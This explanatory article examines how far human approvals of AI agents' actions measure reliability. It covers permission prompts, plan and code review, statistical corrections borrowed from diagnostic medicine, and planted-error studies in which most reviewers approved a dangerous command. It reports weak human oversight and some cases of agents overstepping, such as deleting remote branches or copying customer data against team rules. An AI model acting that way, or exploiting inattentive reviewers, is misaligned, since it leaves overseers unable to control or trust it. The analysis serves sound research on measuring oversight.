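# How biased are human approval decisions as ground truth for agent reliability?

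## What does a human approval of an agent's work record?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using software tools. It takes an action, such as running a command, editing code or changing a customer's booking, then reads the result and picks its next action. Many agents work under human review, which means that at certain points a person approves or rejects what the agent proposes or has produced. The software usually logs these decisions. A 95% approval rate in such a log means that reviewers accepted 95% of the work they judged. Because the logs are large and easy to collect, this rate is a convenient estimate of the agent's reliability, but it may differ from the share of work that the agent got right.

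Using approvals as ground truth assumes that the reviewer's verdict is correct. Diagnostic medicine has long had a similar problem, because researchers must evaluate a new test by comparing it with an existing one that also makes mistakes. Much of what statisticians have worked out for that case also applies to agents. But an approval is less well defined than a laboratory result, and its meaning depends on when the reviewer sees the work and what they are asked.

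### Four kinds of approval

A permission prompt concerns a single action, just before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command or edit and can answer yes, answer yes and save a standing rule for similar actions, or answer no. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard preset for its coding agent, Codex, lets the agent edit files and run commands freely inside the project folder, but the agent stops for edits outside the folder or commands that need the network. Approval rates from Codex and Claude Code therefore cover different mixes of actions, so comparing them would mislead even if both sets of users were equally careful. In both products, users are asked only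 whether the action may run, not whether it is the right action for the task.

Often no person answers an agent's request for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made a second model, a classifier that allows or blocks actions, the default reviewer in Claude Code for subscribers on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Later versions of Claude Code extend that default to interactive sessions on every plan.

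Users approve a plan earlier, before there is finished work to inspect. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan without editing the source code. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but check each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. Approval therefore reflects both whether the user finds the plan acceptable and how closely they intend to supervise the work. A user with some doubts may well approve the plan and choose to check the edits. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before approving it, in which case part of what they approve is their own work. Pressing Shift+Tab at this prompt approves the plan, but elsewhere in the program it switches between permission modes, so a user could approve a plan by accident.

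Code review happens after the agent has written its code and before that code is added to the shared version of the project. Programmers call the proposed changes a pull request, and adding them to the shared version merging. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the reviewer opens the changed files, may comment on single lines, and then chooses "Comment", "Approve" or "Request changes". GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge, but merging is a separate step. A project can require approvals before merging, but GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* notes that owners and administrators can merge without them, and that a request for changes blocks merging only if the project has set a rule that it should. A pull request may therefore be merged without anyone having approved it.

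In the remaining kind of approval, a person confirms a label or a finished task. Someone who checks an agent's labels, say on support tickets, typically sees each ticket next to the suggested label and accepts or corrects it. Reviewers of a finished task may see much more. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged 120 simulated conversations in which an agent served customers of an airline or a shop. Each reviewer had the company's policy, the customer's circumstances, the full transcript and the agent's changes to the database, and answered yes-or-no questions about them. Some of these cases would be very hard to judge without the policy. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the agent cancels it even though the policy doesn't allow it to. The conversation ends politely, so someone with only the transcript would see no sign that the agent had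 broken the policy.

### Sound, acceptable, or only clicked

An approval may record that the work is sound, that the reviewer finds it acceptable, or only that the reviewer clicked "approve." These coincide when a reviewer carefully checks a simple action, but in other cases they can easily differ.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Most of the approved commands may well have been harmless, but an approval from someone who did not read the command is not evidence that it was.

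Some logged approvals do not involve a click. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision, with the verdict and its source, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains the sources. When a user saves a standing rule in an interactive session, the log attributes that one choice to the user. Later actions that match the rule are also logged as "accept", but with the source "config", which also covers company policy, the permission mode and tools that the program treats as inherently safe. In sessions without an interactive screen, later matches are still labelled as the user's decisions, so one choice can look like many. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. A user who dismisses the prompt without answering is logged as having rejected the action. The Codex log also separates decisions by the user from decisions by configuration.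 Anyone who computes an approval rate from such logs has to remove the decisions that no person made.

Whether work is acceptable depends on the reviewer's standards and circumstances. A reviewer may knowingly approve a mediocre change because it is easy to undo, or reject a correct one because the team prefers another style. Such decisions are a reasonable way to run a project, but they make approval a poor record of whether the agent made a mistake.

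Soundness needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Suppose a shop's website charges sales tax twice on some orders, and the team asks its agent for a fix. The agent finds the fault and corrects the totals. But to find it, the agent copied real customer orders to a test machine, which the team's rules forbid. It also pasted the same twelve lines into five files, so the next change in tax law will need five edits. Whether the agent's work was sound depends on whether the definition covers only completing the task, or also following the rules and writing maintainable code.

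Researchers make similar distinctions. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had open-source maintainers review agents' code. When the maintainers asked for changes, they recorded whether the core reason was that the code failed at its main function, broke other code, or was too low in quality. Im had reviewers label task, policy and commitment (the decision to change data or leave it alone) separately.

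Whether an action was within the agent's instructions is one part of its soundness, and the user's informed approval can settle it because it depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have had only local copies in mind. Informed approval from the user would have settled whether the deletion was within the instructions. It would not have settled whether a colleague still needed one of those branches, because the user could be wrong about that.

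### The approval as a reference standard

In medical terms, a human approval serves as a reference standard, the verdict used to measure the accuracy of another check, called the index test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference that perfectly separates the sick from the healthy. A reference standard that is sometimes wrong is imperfect, and every human reviewer is an imperfect reference standard for at least some work.

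A hypothetical table of 1,000 reviewed actions shows what can happen. It assumes a fixed definition of "sound" and an all-knowing observer who fills in the columns.

| | Sound work | Faulty work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer approves | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Reviewer rejects | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Five quantities describe it:

- True reliability, θ, is the share of the agent's actions or outputs that are in fact sound: 800 of 1,000, or 0.80.
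- The approval rate, r, is the share of reviewed actions or outputs that a human approves: 880 of 1,000, or 0.88.
- The correct acceptance rate, s, is the share of sound work that a reviewer approves: 760 of 800, or 0.95.
- The false approval rate, α, is the share of faulty work that a reviewer approves: 120 of 200, or 0.60.
- The discrimination gap, Δ, is s minus α, which comes to 0.35. It measures how much more often sound work wins approval than faulty work.

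An ordinary log contains only the right-hand column. We can calculate r from it, but calculating θ, s, α and Δ requires knowing which actions were sound. The gap Δ matters most for judging an approval's value as evidence. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a reviewer who approves everything or flips a coin. Verdicts from reviewers with a gap of 0 carry no information about which work is sound, whatever their approval rates.

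Medical papers mostly use the terms sensitivity and specificity. For a check that looks for faults, sensitivity is the share of faulty work it flags, and specificity is the share of sound work it passes. A reviewer therefore has sensitivity 1 − α and specificity s, which are 0.40 and 0.95 here. Some papers count approval as the positive result, which swaps the two terms, so that sensitivity is s and specificity is 1 − α.

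A reference standard needs more than accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental imaging research, distinguishes accuracy from independence (whether the experts reached the reference verdict without access to the index data) and from construct validity (whether the label describes the condition the researchers claim to detect). These distinctions are also useful for approvals. A programmer who has read an agent's own account of its code may judge the code very accurately, but the verdict isn't independent. A verdict may also be accurate and independent but lack construct validity, for example if it concerns coding style when the question was whether the agent followed the security rules.

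### Two uses of approvals

People put approvals to two uses, and the same mistakes do different damage in each.

One use of approvals is to estimate the agent's reliability, much as the share of people who test positive is used to estimate how common a disease is. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, warn that the share of positive tests (the apparent prevalence) does not typically equal the share of people who have the disease (the true prevalence), because some positives are false and some cases go undetected. Here the approval rate r is the apparent prevalence and θ is the true one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) presents a standard way to calculate the true prevalence from the apparent one when the test's error rates are known. The method fails when the test is equally likely to be positive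 for people with and without the condition, which for a reviewer means a gap Δ of zero.

The other use of human verdicts is to score an automatic check, such as a classifier that flags risky commands. In the terms used to evaluate medical diagnostics, the check is the index test and the human verdict is the reference standard. When Anthropic tested the classifier behind auto mode, one of its test sets held 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic gathered them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excluded any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody later flagged.

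When approvals are used to estimate reliability, a reviewer's mistakes can partly cancel. In the constructed table, the reviewer approves 120 faulty actions and rejects 40 sound ones, so the approval rate overstates true reliability by only 80 actions in 1,000. With other numbers, r could equal θ exactly even if the reviewer was wrong about hundreds of actions. The mistakes don't cancel when approvals are used to score a check. A flawless check would disagree with this reviewer on all 160 mistaken verdicts, so its measured accuracy would be only 84%.

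Approvals can mislead in either use in four ways:

- Reviewers make mistakes, approving faulty work and rejecting sound work.
- Anchoring occurs when the proposal that a reviewer has seen pulls the verdict towards itself.
- Partial verification bias arises when only some cases get the reference verdict and the choice depends on how they looked.
- Reviewers can be mistaken together, which breaks conditional independence, the condition that once it is known whether the work is sound, one verdict carries no information about another.

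Two reviewers can overlook the same fault, and their agreement is then easily mistaken for confirmation. This is a problem because a second opinion is the natural way to check a doubtful verdict.

There are several ways to estimate the truth without a perfect reviewer. A latent class model is a statistical model that infers the unobserved truth from the pattern of several imperfect verdicts. It requires an assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy. In adjudication, another expert or a panel of experts decides the reference verdict. In a random audit, experts check cases sampled at random with known probabilities, including actions that looked too routine to review.

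## How far does reviewer error move the measured reliability?

The approval rate has two parts. Approved sound work contributes sθ, and approved faulty work contributes α(1 − θ):

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias, the distance between the measured reliability and the true one:

r − θ = α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is faulty work that reviewers approved, which raises the approval rate. The second is sound work that they rejected, which lowers it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two equations for people who mark language models' answers as right or wrong. The bias doesn't depend on the number of verdicts, so collecting ten times as many gives a more precise estimate of r without bringing r closer to θ.

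### When the two errors cancel

The approval rate equals the true reliability θ when wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally common, which happens at θ = α/(α + 1 − s). For a hypothetical reviewer who approves 95% of correct actions (s = 0.95) and 30% of incorrect ones (α = 0.30), this threshold is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. The approval rate overstates the reliability of agents below the threshold and understates it for agents above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for language models that grade other models' answers. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so the threshold is 75%.

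An agent's θ equals the threshold only by luck, because the threshold depends only on the reviewer's error rates and θ only on the agent's work. If a new version of the agent makes fewer mistakes, or the reviewers get tired and α rises, the two no longer match. Even at the threshold, the constructed reviewer approves about 43 faulty actions in every 1,000 and rejects about 43 sound ones. An audit that finds one agent's approval rate about right is therefore weak evidence that approval rates are right for other agents.

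### Differences between agents shrink

Suppose the same constructed reviewer judges two agents, one with a true reliability of 80% and the other 90%. The approval rates are:

- 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.82 for the first agent
- 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.885 for the second

Both measured figures are close to the true ones. The first is 2 points too high and the second is 1.5 points too low, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.5. The second agent makes half as many mistakes as the first, but its rejection rate is only about a third lower (11.5%, compared with 18%).

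The shrinkage factor is the discrimination gap, Δ. Subtracting one agent's equation for r from the other's leaves Δ times the difference in θ, here 0.65 × 10 points. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Balanced Accuracy* for any judge, human or model, and point out that the factor is Youden's J, which medical researchers have used since 1950 to rate diagnostic tests. With a less careful reviewer, whose α is 0.60, the same two agents would get approval rates of 88% and 91.5%, a difference small enough to be easy to dismiss as noise.

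All this assumes that s and α are the same for both agents, and they may not be. Suppose one agent is 80% reliable and makes obvious mistakes, of which reviewers approve 20%. The other is 75% reliable, but its mistakes look plausible and reviewers approve 60% of them. With s at 0.95 for both, the approval rates are 80% and 86%, so the less reliable agent is approved more often.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data, with language models as the judges. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's gap was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates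 put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the bias that results when error rates measured elsewhere don't fit the agent being evaluated.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If s and α are known, the equation for r can be solved for θ. Moving α to the left gives r − α = θ(s − α), and therefore:

θ = (r − α)/(s − α)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of disease prevalence and show how to correct it. Medical versions of the formula use sensitivity and specificity, but they are the same equation with a positive test in place of an approval.

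The adjustment can be large even when the test is good. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In validation data, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, because infection was so rare that even a 3% false positive rate produced more than half of the positives. The specificity estimate comes from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, so the corrected figure also has considerable sampling error.

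The correction is hard to apply to agents because s and α are seldom known, although experiments with planted errors give some idea of α. The table applies it to one approval rate, r = 0.82, under different assumptions about the reviewer. All the values are hypothetical.

| | α = 0.20 | α = 0.30 | α = 0.40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s = 0.90 | 88.6% | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| s = 0.95 | 82.7% | 80.0% | 76.4% |
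| s = 1.00 | 77.5% | 74.3% | 70.0% |

Along the middle row, the corrected reliability falls from 83% to 76% as the assumed α rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Within each column, the effect is larger, and raising s by only 0.10 lowers the estimate by 11 to 14 points. Most of the agent's work is sound, so a small error in s affects far more actions than the same error in α. A correction therefore needs a good estimate of how often reviewers reject sound work, as well as how often they miss faults, although concerns about approvals usually focus on the missed faults.

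### Why no correction works near Δ = 0

The correction divides by Δ, so any error in r grows by a factor of 1/Δ, which is tolerable at Δ = 0.65. But users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. If, for illustration, they approve 99% of sound actions and 50% of faulty ones, the agent's true reliability is 96%. It falls to 78% if they approve 90% of faulty actions, and to 50% if they approve 95%. In that last case Δ is only 0.04, so an approval rate of 98% instead of 97% would raise the reliability estimate from 50% to 75%.

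When Δ = 0, no formula can recover the agent's reliability from r, because r equals α whether the agent is flawless or useless. Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure deserves the name "test" only if it detects disease better than chance. But their formula also works for a procedure that does worse than chance, because a reviewer who reliably prefers faulty work still gives information about which work is faulty.

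Some newer methods avoid the division. Prediction-powered inference starts from the raw rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a sample with trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method's estimates vary less in large samples than Rogan–Gladen estimates do. Fiedler shows that in a refined version of the method, the weight on the judge's verdicts (here, the approvals) approaches zero as Δ does, so the estimate sensibly falls back on the trusted labels alone.

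### One verdict per case is not enough

An approval log with one verdict per action is not enough to estimate s and α, because it yields a single number, r, and the equation has three unknowns. An approval rate of 82% fits a perfect reviewer and an agent that is 82% reliable, but it equally fits a reviewer with s = 0.90 and α = 0.70 and an agent that is 60% reliable. A reviewer who approves 82% of actions at random would also produce this rate, whatever the value of θ. Choi and colleagues similarly conclude that when human reviewers' error rates are unknown, one noisy label per output does not generally determine accuracy without further assumptions, repeated labels or adjudication.

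Some combinations of s and α are inconsistent with the log. If reviewers do better than chance, r must lie between α and s, because it is a weighted average of the two. For example, with an approval rate of 82%, assuming s = 0.80 and α = 0.30 gives a corrected reliability of 104%. A result above 100% means that at least one of the assumed rates is wrong for this log or, if the log is small, that chance may have pushed r out of range. It does not show which rate to change.

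A log with no rejections gives no basis for estimating how many faults reviewers missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the conversations of deployed transaction agents, and found that it caught only about one in five known failure patterns. If such a check reports faults in 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, correcting for missed faults implies that about 50% are faulty. The paper treats this as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the share of failure patterns caught is not the same as the share of faulty turns caught. In one batch the check reported no faults, so the correction had nothing to scale up. Likewise, when human reviewers approve everything, every action may have been sound, or the reviewers may not have been looking.

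### Scoring a check against imperfect reviewers

Now suppose that human verdicts serve to score an automatic fault check with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The reviewers are the constructed ones from before, with a sensitivity of 70% (1 − α) and a specificity of 95% (s), and 20% of the work is faulty. Suppose also that the check and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. For 1,000 actions, the counts are:

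| | Actions | Check flags | Check passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty, reviewer rejects | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| Sound, reviewer rejects | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Faulty, reviewer approves | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Sound, reviewer approves | 760 | 76 | 684 |

An evaluator who trusts the reviewers counts the 180 rejected actions as faulty and the 820 approved actions as sound. The check flagged 126 + 4 = 130 of the rejected actions, so its apparent sensitivity is 130/180, or 72%. It passed 6 + 684 = 690 of the approved actions, so its apparent specificity is 690/820, or 84%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives the general formulas, which add up the same four groups.

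The check also raises 130 apparent false alarms, 54 of which are real faults that the reviewers missed. If a team adjusted the check until those alarms stopped, it would miss the same kinds of faults that the reviewers miss.

The distortion also depends on how much of the agent's work is faulty. If only 5% is faulty, with the same check and the same reviewers, the check's apparent sensitivity drops to 44%, because most of the work reviewers reject is now sound, and the check correctly passes it. So a check can seem to get worse when the agent improves. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where the new test and the reference often both depend on unreliable readings by experts. Uncorrected estimates of sensitivity and specificity were too low, by amounts that varied with how common the abnormality was.

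If the reviewers' error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction can recover the true figures. The check flagged 260 actions, and the reviewers approved 130 of them, or 50%. The correction gives a sound share of (0.50 − 0.30)/0.65, or about 31%, so 80 of the flagged actions were sound and 180 were faulty. The same correction applied to the whole log gives 200 faulty actions. The check caught 180 of them, so its true sensitivity is 90%.

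Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested an equivalent method by Staquet and colleagues on simulated data. It recovered the true accuracy when errors were independent, but it could give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. A good agent may well have a fault rate below 10%. In a real study of a cell test for precancerous lesions, scored against an imperfect biopsy, the method raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. A second method, which they attribute to Brenner, lowered it to 50%. Sherwin believes they misread Brenner, whose equations calculate apparent accuracy from true accuracy. If so, the second method added the biopsy's errors again instead of removing them.

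The correction requires independence, meaning that reviewers judge flagged actions as accurately as any others. If the check and the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the bias can change direction. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to reach 96%, because it tends to detect the same patients as the reference.

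### High agreement with a small gap

High agreement with expert judgement, say 95%, does not show that reviewers can tell sound work from faulty work. Overall agreement is θs + (1 − θ)(1 − α), and when most work is sound, the first term dominates. If an agent is 95% reliable, a reviewer who approves everything agrees with the truth 95% of the time but has a gap (s − α) of zero. A reviewer who approves 93% of the same agent's sound work and 20% of its faulty work agrees only 92% of the time but has a gap of 0.73.

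Collot and colleagues describe a real choice of this kind between two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 labelled responses of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second was more accurate overall (90% against 85%) but had a smaller gap, Δ (0.49 against 0.61), so it would shrink measured differences between models more. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it always ranks judges in the same order as Δ. They warn against Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, because it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well.

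Choi and colleagues found the same problem among current models. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, 84% of its verdicts were correct. But GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate. They calculated that measuring Sonnet's error rates precisely enough to correct its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of GPT-5.5's answers directly.

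## How often do reviewers miss a planted error?

Error seeding can estimate the false approval rate α, which can't be determined from an approval log alone. Experimenters plant known faults among the cases reviewers judge, without pointing them out, and count how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers approve k of n planted faults, k/n estimates α, at least for faults of that kind. About 100 planted faults are enough to put the estimate within about ten percentage points of the true rate. Estimating the correct acceptance rate s requires cases known to be sound, and many seeding experiments don't report any.

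### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic published a seeding study in August 2026, when it made its classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

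Of the 1,053 testers, 143 caught the command, or 13.6%. The other 910 approved it, which puts α at 0.864, with a sampling error of about two points either way. (The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.)

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers who saw the command early still approved it.

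Inattention has other likely causes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing side effects. Some prompts are also hard to judge however carefully the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

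Many Claude Code users have stopped answering some or all of the permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% have at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see but reject 39% of plans, so the habit of approving seems to come more from the prompts being small and frequent than from users' general attitude to the agent. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

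### What the approval rate implies

As an exercise, we can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the approval rate from real use (r = 0.97), using the false approval rate from the experiment (α = 0.864). The estimated share of sound commands is (0.97 − 0.864)/(s − 0.864), where s is the approval rate for sound commands. The table also includes the rates for dangerous commands early and late in a session, assuming the 97% approval rate holds throughout.

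| | Early in session (α = 0.83) | All testers (α = 0.864) | After 50 prompts (α = 0.95) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| s = 1.00 | 82% | 78% | 40% |
| s = 0.98 | 93% | 91% | 67% |
| s = 0.97 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the overall α, the estimated share of commands that were sound rises from 78% to 100% as s falls from 1 to 0.97. Nobody has measured s for these users, so the approval rate is almost no evidence of how many commands were sound. The estimate is just as sensitive to small changes in r. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier article, which would lower the estimate from 78% to 49% if s = 1.

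The true share is probably near the top of the range, since most commands that coding agents run are routine. But then nearly all of the 3% that users reject are also sound, so the rejections are no better evidence than the approvals.

The experiment may also be a poor guide to α in real use. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than developers whose own files are at risk. They may also have known less about what a command could damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful, and the planted command was blatant, while a natural mistake, such as deleting a branch that a colleague still needs, can look exactly like a sensible command. It is also unclear how much the testers resemble ordinary users. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the programmer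 Simon Willison describes them as paid developers.

Planting only one error per tester helps keep testers from becoming suspicious, but it can't show whether a few of them are reliably careful or all of them are occasionally careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the result favours the change it was announcing.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. So users do let harmful actions through outside the laboratory, but these figures can't be used to calculate α because they leave out the harmful actions that users stopped.

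### Planted faults in code and text

Reviewers do better when they have a finished piece of work to examine, but they still miss many planted faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

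Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases and submitted faulty code in the other 43, so α was about 0.61. In 65 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in 23 of those the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. When participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a team couldn't rely on reviewers' confidence to find the bad approvals.

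Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on the fix rate.

Studies of other kinds of text have produced similar miss rates. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. In it, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

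*EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, is more useful for correction because it measured both error rates. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so α is 0.56, s is 0.90 and the discrimination gap Δ is 0.34. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for ratings off by two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. Experts rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem in the AI's.

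People miss planted errors in human work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which researchers inserted errors into scientific manuscripts. In one, 221 peer reviewers found an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, and short training courses helped only a little. These reviewers were presumably reading for errors, so α can be high even without an AI author or a tired user.

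### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Faults were common in most of these experiments. Two-thirds of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained one, counting defects that failed the automatic checks. A good agent makes far fewer mistakes, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Later studies found the effect with baggage X-rays, road hazards and medical images.

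In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Prevalence was not the only difference, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But every cancer missed in normal work was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven of the 15 were found by all six, so the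 images did contain visible signs.

False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If a reading of "normal" counts as approval, the radiologists had α = 0.30 and s = 0.80 in the clinic, and α = 0.12 and s = 0.73 in the laboratory. If an agent's reviewers had the same error rates as the radiologists in the clinic, and 1% of the agent's work was faulty, they would approve 79.5% of it. Correcting this figure with the laboratory error rates would give a reliability of 111%. Error rates measured on a test with many faults may therefore not apply to work that has few.

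*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had a large effect on how much evidence people needed before reporting a target (1.80 standard deviations), but no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. Professionals' evidence thresholds shifted about as much as novices'. The published studies show signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

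A higher threshold changes both of a reviewer's error rates. Suppose that each action gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and that faulty actions score two standard deviations higher on average than sound ones. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold, measured here in standard deviations above the average sound action:

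| Threshold | s | α | Δ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

This constructed reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows, but at the highest threshold α is close to that of Anthropic's testers and Δ is small. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that people can't recognise a dangerous command. They may have come to expect safe commands so strongly that they need strong evidence of danger before they reject one.

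Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Either explanation could apply to permission prompts, but the remedies would differ. A reviewer with a high threshold for flagging errors needs a reason to be more suspicious, while one whose mind has wandered may need a break or fewer prompts.

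Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An agent's user gets similar feedback whenever an approved command runs without trouble. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This may be the same effect, but the evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure.

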